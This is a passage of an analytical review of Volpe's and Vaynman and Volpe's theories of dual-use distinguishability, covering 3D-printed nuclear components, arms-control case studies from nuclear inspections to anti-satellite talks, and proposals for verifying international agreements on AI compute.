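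A technology could also affect competition without affecting latency, contrary to what the null hypothesis assumes. If nearly every state can build centrifuges anyway, rivals depend even more on what they know about each other's purposes. Any monitoring tool that worked would then reduce tension, even if printing added nothing to any state's capacity.

#### Montgomery's four stages

Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect, because obstacles usually arise at each of four stages. New users first have to gain access to a technology (diffusion), and export controls or sabotage may stop them. They then have to put it into production (adoption), which is hard without practical skill and an industrial base. Next they have to rebuild their existing systems around it (integration), which bad governance or a weak motive can hinder. Finally, other states try to contain or reverse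 the spread (stabilization). He notes that states transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success.

The main case is A.Q. Khan's network because it seemed to make proliferation easy, yet the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down. Khan complained that his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

Montgomery sees similar obstacles for 3D printing, including slow build rates and trouble with large components. He grants that printing may leave less waste for intelligence agencies to notice. But printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped analysts find a covert North Korean enrichment site. Orders for special metal powders could also be a warning, as orders for aluminium tubes were in the past.

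The tubes show how unreliable such warnings can be. North Korea's order turned out to be a good clue, but Iraq had bought its tubes for rocket motors. American officials mistook the Iraqi tubes for centrifuge parts and cited them in the case for the 2003 invasion. This is a clear example of the danger Volpe describes, in which rivals misread a dual-use purchase and go to war.

Montgomery and Volpe also measure different outcomes. Montgomery asks whether more states get the bomb, and he counts sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium program, among the reactions that prevent this. Volpe asks whether states race for arms or attack one another, so for him the same sabotage would be a sign of the conflict he wants to predict. If no new state acquired nuclear weapons because rivals kept sabotaging each other's plants, Montgomery's forecast would be right, but that would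 not support the null hypothesis.

Montgomery (2025) announced the essay that September, along with commentary by four other people. Later that month, Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, described an intensifying race between technologies that help states proliferate and technologies that help others detect proliferation. Either side can lead such a race for a time, and Montgomery's own history is consistent with this. Governments tightened export controls after they discovered Iraq's secret program and Khan's network, both of which had by then been running for years.

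### Nuclear printing by late 2026

As of late 2026, there was no public evidence that a state had used 3D printing to get its first nuclear weapon. Support for that statement is thin, because Volpe in 2019 and Montgomery in 2025 both wrote that there was no sign of this danger materialising but relied on the same 2017 report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California. Suckau's more recent survey reaches the same conclusion.

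Montgomery thinks 3D printing is more likely to improve the arsenals of states that already have nuclear weapons than to create new arsenals. American weapons laboratories openly use printing in their work on the existing stockpile.

The civil nuclear industry has adopted 3D printing slowly, mostly for small parts that contain no fuel. Westinghouse installed a printed plugging device in a reactor at Byron, Illinois, in 2020, and in 2021 the Tennessee Valley Authority began using four printed fuel-assembly brackets at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In 2025 the builders of Kairos Power's Hermes demonstration reactor in Tennessee used large printed moulds to cast concrete. Chinese engineers presented a printed fuel element in 2016, but power stations still run on conventionally made fuel. The industry is a long way from printing any certified part on demand, so it has produced little of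 the data that Volpe's first test and his monitoring network would need.

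## How the idea became a general theory of arms control

Volpe's article drew modest attention. The publisher's page for *Dual-use Distinguishability* shows 17 citations and 5,769 views. Routledge reprinted Volpe's text as a book chapter, and the trade site 3DPrint.com summarised it for the printing industry in *Is Additive Manufacturing a Threat to Nuclear Program Security Worldwide?*

A related account, *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, combines the usual spiral of fear and response with the study of how speakers justify extraordinary measures by presenting something as a threat. Volpe's theory leaves out the speakers and uses the technology alone to explain how well outsiders can tell peaceful from military uses. Iraq's aluminium tubes suggest that both the technology and the speakers matter, because American officials had to present an ambiguous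 purchase as part of a bomb program before it could help to justify a war.

The main successor to the 2019 article is *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which Volpe wrote with Jane Vaynman, then a political scientist at Temple University. They credit the 2019 article as the origin of the concept and turn the concept into a theory of arms control. The 2023 article appeared in *International Organization* and won that journal's 2023 award for the best research article by an untenured scholar, according to a podcast episode about the article (Vaynman, Volpe and Landgraf, 2025).

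### From rivalry to agreements

In 2019 Volpe asked whether a new technology would make rivals compete, and he and Vaynman later asked which technologies rivals can agree to limit. Every modern arms control agreement covers something with a civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail. Earlier scholars often treated dual use as a yes-or-no property, which puts armoured vehicles in the same class as uranium plants.

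The new article defines distinguishability as how easily others can detect whether a state's activities are military or civilian. The authors rate it as high or low based on four attributes. The first is how much the military and civilian versions differ physically. Warships differ from merchant ships in size, shape and material, whereas some lethal agents with peaceful uses are microscopic. The second is how far the military and civilian development paths overlap, because a state can more easily hide a weapon that comes off the same production line as a civilian product. The third is deployment, which can separate two uses of the same technology, as when a state launches space rockets from open pads and keeps its missiles in remote silos. The fourth is conversion speed, since a slow conversion gives other states longer to notice. When the attributes support different ratings, the authors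 decide which matters most in that case.

This version avoids the 2019 article's difficulty with satellites because it drops the condition that a technology must add to the capacity to make weapons. It also separates the technology being observed from the tools used to observe it, and holds the tools constant.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states can send inspectors to tell them apart. But inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, and the 2019 theory had no variable for this. Vaynman and Volpe add integration, which measures how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. They judge it by the range of uses and by marginal cost, because cheap technologies spread further.

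A technology can be more integrated into the military than into the civilian economy, or the reverse. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians need it for little besides avalanche control. Chemical weapons are confined to a few specialised units, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

Drones are high on both. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it wasn't making them. They might learn where the country would build military drones in a war, and a rival could then target the factory. They might also see how the company builds its power systems, which a foreign competitor could copy. The authors assume that governments worry more about the military damage than the economic damage.

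The argument comes down to two limits. Let *d* be the least monitoring that would catch a serious violation, and *s* the most that a state would tolerate. An agreement can work only if

*d* ≤ *s*

Low distinguishability raises *d*, the detection constraint, and high integration lowers *s*, the disclosure constraint. Combining the two gives four zones.

In the permissive zone, the technology has few uses, and its military uses are easy to tell from its peaceful ones. States need little monitoring and could tolerate a lot, so the technology hardly restricts the kind of agreement they can make. In the dead zone, the technology has many uses, and the military ones are hard to tell from the peaceful ones. States need a lot of monitoring but can tolerate little, so no agreement is likely to work.

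The prospects in the other two zones are modest. A technology that is hard to distinguish but has few uses falls under the detection constraint. States need intrusive inspections and can usually accept them, especially if the agreement covers a narrow range of activities. A technology that is easy to distinguish but has many uses falls under the disclosure constraint. States will resist intrusive inspections but can often manage without them, by relying on their own intelligence agencies or limiting where and when inspectors may go.

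### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform in the modern era. They compiled 24 from existing lists and checked them against the text of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they looked at whether states reached an agreement, how the states monitored it, and what the negotiators said about detection and disclosure.

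| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | The authors' rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | 2 strong |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

They rate 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. Three of the neutral cases are limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, where power may explain the outcome better than technology does. In the other two, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to want an agreement.

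No episode counts against the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves and knew how each negotiation had ended. They published their codebook and case studies, so readers can check their judgments, some of which are open to dispute. They give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemical weapons under the detection constraint, where the Chemical Weapons Convention and its intrusive inspections count as strong support, and biological weapons in the dead zone, where a convention without a verification protocol counts as moderate support. They justify the first choice by saying that chemical weapons had a niche role in armed forces, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. If they had put both in the same zone, one of the two treaties would have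 been harder to explain.

Motor vehicles are another doubtful case. The authors rate the lack of any agreement on them as strong support for the dead zone, although they record no attempt to negotiate an agreement. They rate the lack of any agreement on early firearms as only neutral.

### The nuclear case

The authors' leading example of the detection constraint is nuclear technology, by which they mean mainly the capacity to make fissile material. They score it low on all four attributes of distinguishability and cite declassified documents as evidence. According to a 1957 US intelligence report, a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants needed little further investment to begin a weapons program. A 1963 estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1968 the State Department concluded that the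 countries with the most advanced peaceful programs would be the closest to a bomb.

Officials expected early on that they would need inspectors. An American official wrote in 1955 that efficient monitoring might require complete access to the plants. Ten years later Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House that IAEA inspectors at a centrifuge plant would need continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings. They would measure the electricity and uranium going in, the declared product coming out and the leftover uranium. During the negotiations for the NPT, another official explained that the United States could often find nuclear facilities by itself but usually couldn't tell what went on inside them.

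The authors argue that states accepted inspections because reactors and enrichment plants are expensive, have few uses and are mostly separate from other industry, so an inspector learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on industry, but only on the civil nuclear industry. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if inspections confirmed that West Germany had no secret bomb. To calm fears of espionage, President Lyndon Johnson offered to put peaceful American facilities under inspection too.

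In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe describe later agreements that followed the same pattern. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, but its members could agree only to "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret program, the Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA stronger tools for finding hidden nuclear work, though not general access to conventional military bases. The deals with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 also combined narrow limits with close inspection, and Iran refused to discuss anything outside its nuclear program.

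The case fits the theory well, but it doesn't show how much the technology mattered compared with politics. Other scholars explain the NPT by the superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb and the pressure they put on weaker states. Vaynman and Volpe don't reject that explanation, but they argue that the superpowers could get their bargain only because inspections were tolerable.

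Integration also measures how many other secrets an inspection could expose, which is different from how much a state would lose if the nuclear information leaked. The authors acknowledge that inspection data could help an enemy target nuclear plants, but they consider the risk modest because the data reveals little about other forces. A government that expects an attack on those plants may disagree. In 2021 an Iranian lawmaker linked inspections to "sabotage and infiltration", and Israel has since attacked Iran's nuclear program.

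### Rockets and satellites

Long-range rockets began in the same zone as nuclear technology but later left it. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites for missiles and for space flights. The United States therefore asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

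By the early 1970s space rockets and missiles looked different. Space rockets had grown larger, still used liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites, while both countries had moved missiles into hardened silos. US intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate. Rockets still had few uses, so only their distinguishability had changed, and this moved them into the permissive zone. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits on intercontinental missiles.

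Other scholars credit better satellites, or the Soviet Union's having caught up in nuclear forces. The authors have a good answer on satellites, because by 1962 American analysts had found the Soviet launch sites but could not tell what the rockets were for. Their answer on parity is weaker, because the Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and so had a reason to reject a freeze whatever its rockets looked like.

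The rocket case also shows that the detection constraint doesn't predict whether states will accept inspections. Nuclear technology and early rockets have the same scores, yet states accepted inspections for nuclear technology and refused them for rockets. The authors count both outcomes as strong support because they expected the detection problem to be severe and only sometimes solvable. To predict the outcome, they would need to measure how far apart *d* and *s* are.

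Space technology moved in the opposite direction, from the permissive zone into the dead zone. Early satellites had few uses, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses increasingly depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

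That report almost summarizes the theory, but a government that doesn't want a treaty has good reason to call it unverifiable. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about the earlier talks on a nuclear test ban, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists could estimate the chance of missing a hidden test, but politicians decided how much risk to accept, and opponents of a ban could treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject it. Official statements about verification are therefore weaker evidence of a technological obstacle than they seem.

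### The two articles compared

Vaynman and Volpe credit the 2019 article in a footnote to their 2023 article but don't compare the two. In 2019 Volpe expected technologies that blur peaceful and military purposes to draw states into rivalry. In 2023 he and Vaynman argued that the same blurring makes agreement harder, but still possible if inspectors can get access. These predictions are compatible, since inspections are one way for states to escape the rivalry, but a successful treaty in the 2023 article can't confirm the 2019 article's claims about conflict.

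The 2023 study also leaves out 3D printing, the technology Volpe started with. It excludes means of production, because they are neither weapons nor platforms for weapons. In the online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe still give 3D printing a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration, which would put it in the dead zone. They explain that including such technologies would unfairly favor the theory, because states gain little from limiting them and rarely try.

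One episode in their appendix does resemble 3D printing. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to stop some 7,000 German factories from making arms while letting them produce civilian goods. They were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war material, but many machines could do both jobs. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors left much of the machinery in place and had to keep coming back, sometimes without warning. Defeated Germany had little choice but to admit them, whereas a country that uses 3D printers today could refuse.

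In 2019 Volpe urged scholars to look for changes in distinguishability over time. The new study does this for rockets, satellites, drones and firearms, but it gives nuclear technology a single low score from 1945 to 2020. That score hides the difference Volpe had stressed between gas centrifuges and light water reactors. It also fits poorly with the study's own evidence. The authors quote a 1975 CIA study that found the line between civil and military nuclear resources "fading", and they write that the two later became easier to tell apart as governments seeking weapons moved the work to hidden sites. High and low scores may be too coarse to show such changes.

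Integration is the most useful addition for judging Volpe's proposal to monitor networked printers. The authors argue that nuclear inspections work because nuclear plants are isolated. Printers are not isolated, and their data could expose a company's other work. Monitoring them is meant to make nuclear programs easier to interpret, but it could also make inspections harder to accept. Governments could restrict what inspectors see, as they have with other widely used technologies. For example, they might release only the records of nuclear parts, but someone would still have to check that no nuclear part was missing from those records.

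### Artificial intelligence

Vaynman and Volpe end by predicting that attempts to control military AI will fail. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and they expect states to refuse such inspections because so much else will depend on the same technology. They suggest that states instead regulate the visible effects of what a state does with AI, even though a violation would be discovered only after the damage was done. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the two variables and agree about AI in general. They are more hopeful about stopping a state project to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because such a project would need unusually large data centres and the economy wouldn't depend on it until it succeeded. But Daley points out that one computing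 cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, which makes a separate project harder to identify than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

Research on verification gives some reason to doubt the forecast. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, including security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They want the technical checks to work without revealing the models, data or code. If they did, states could monitor more without disclosing more, and AI could leave the dead zone. But much of the equipment has yet to be built or stress-tested, and the methods cover work on thousands of chips over several months, so a small military system could escape them. *Fingerprinting All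 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Daley warns that rivals could use better analysis of such records to infer secrets as well as to catch cheating, and that states might therefore allow less monitoring as the tools improved.
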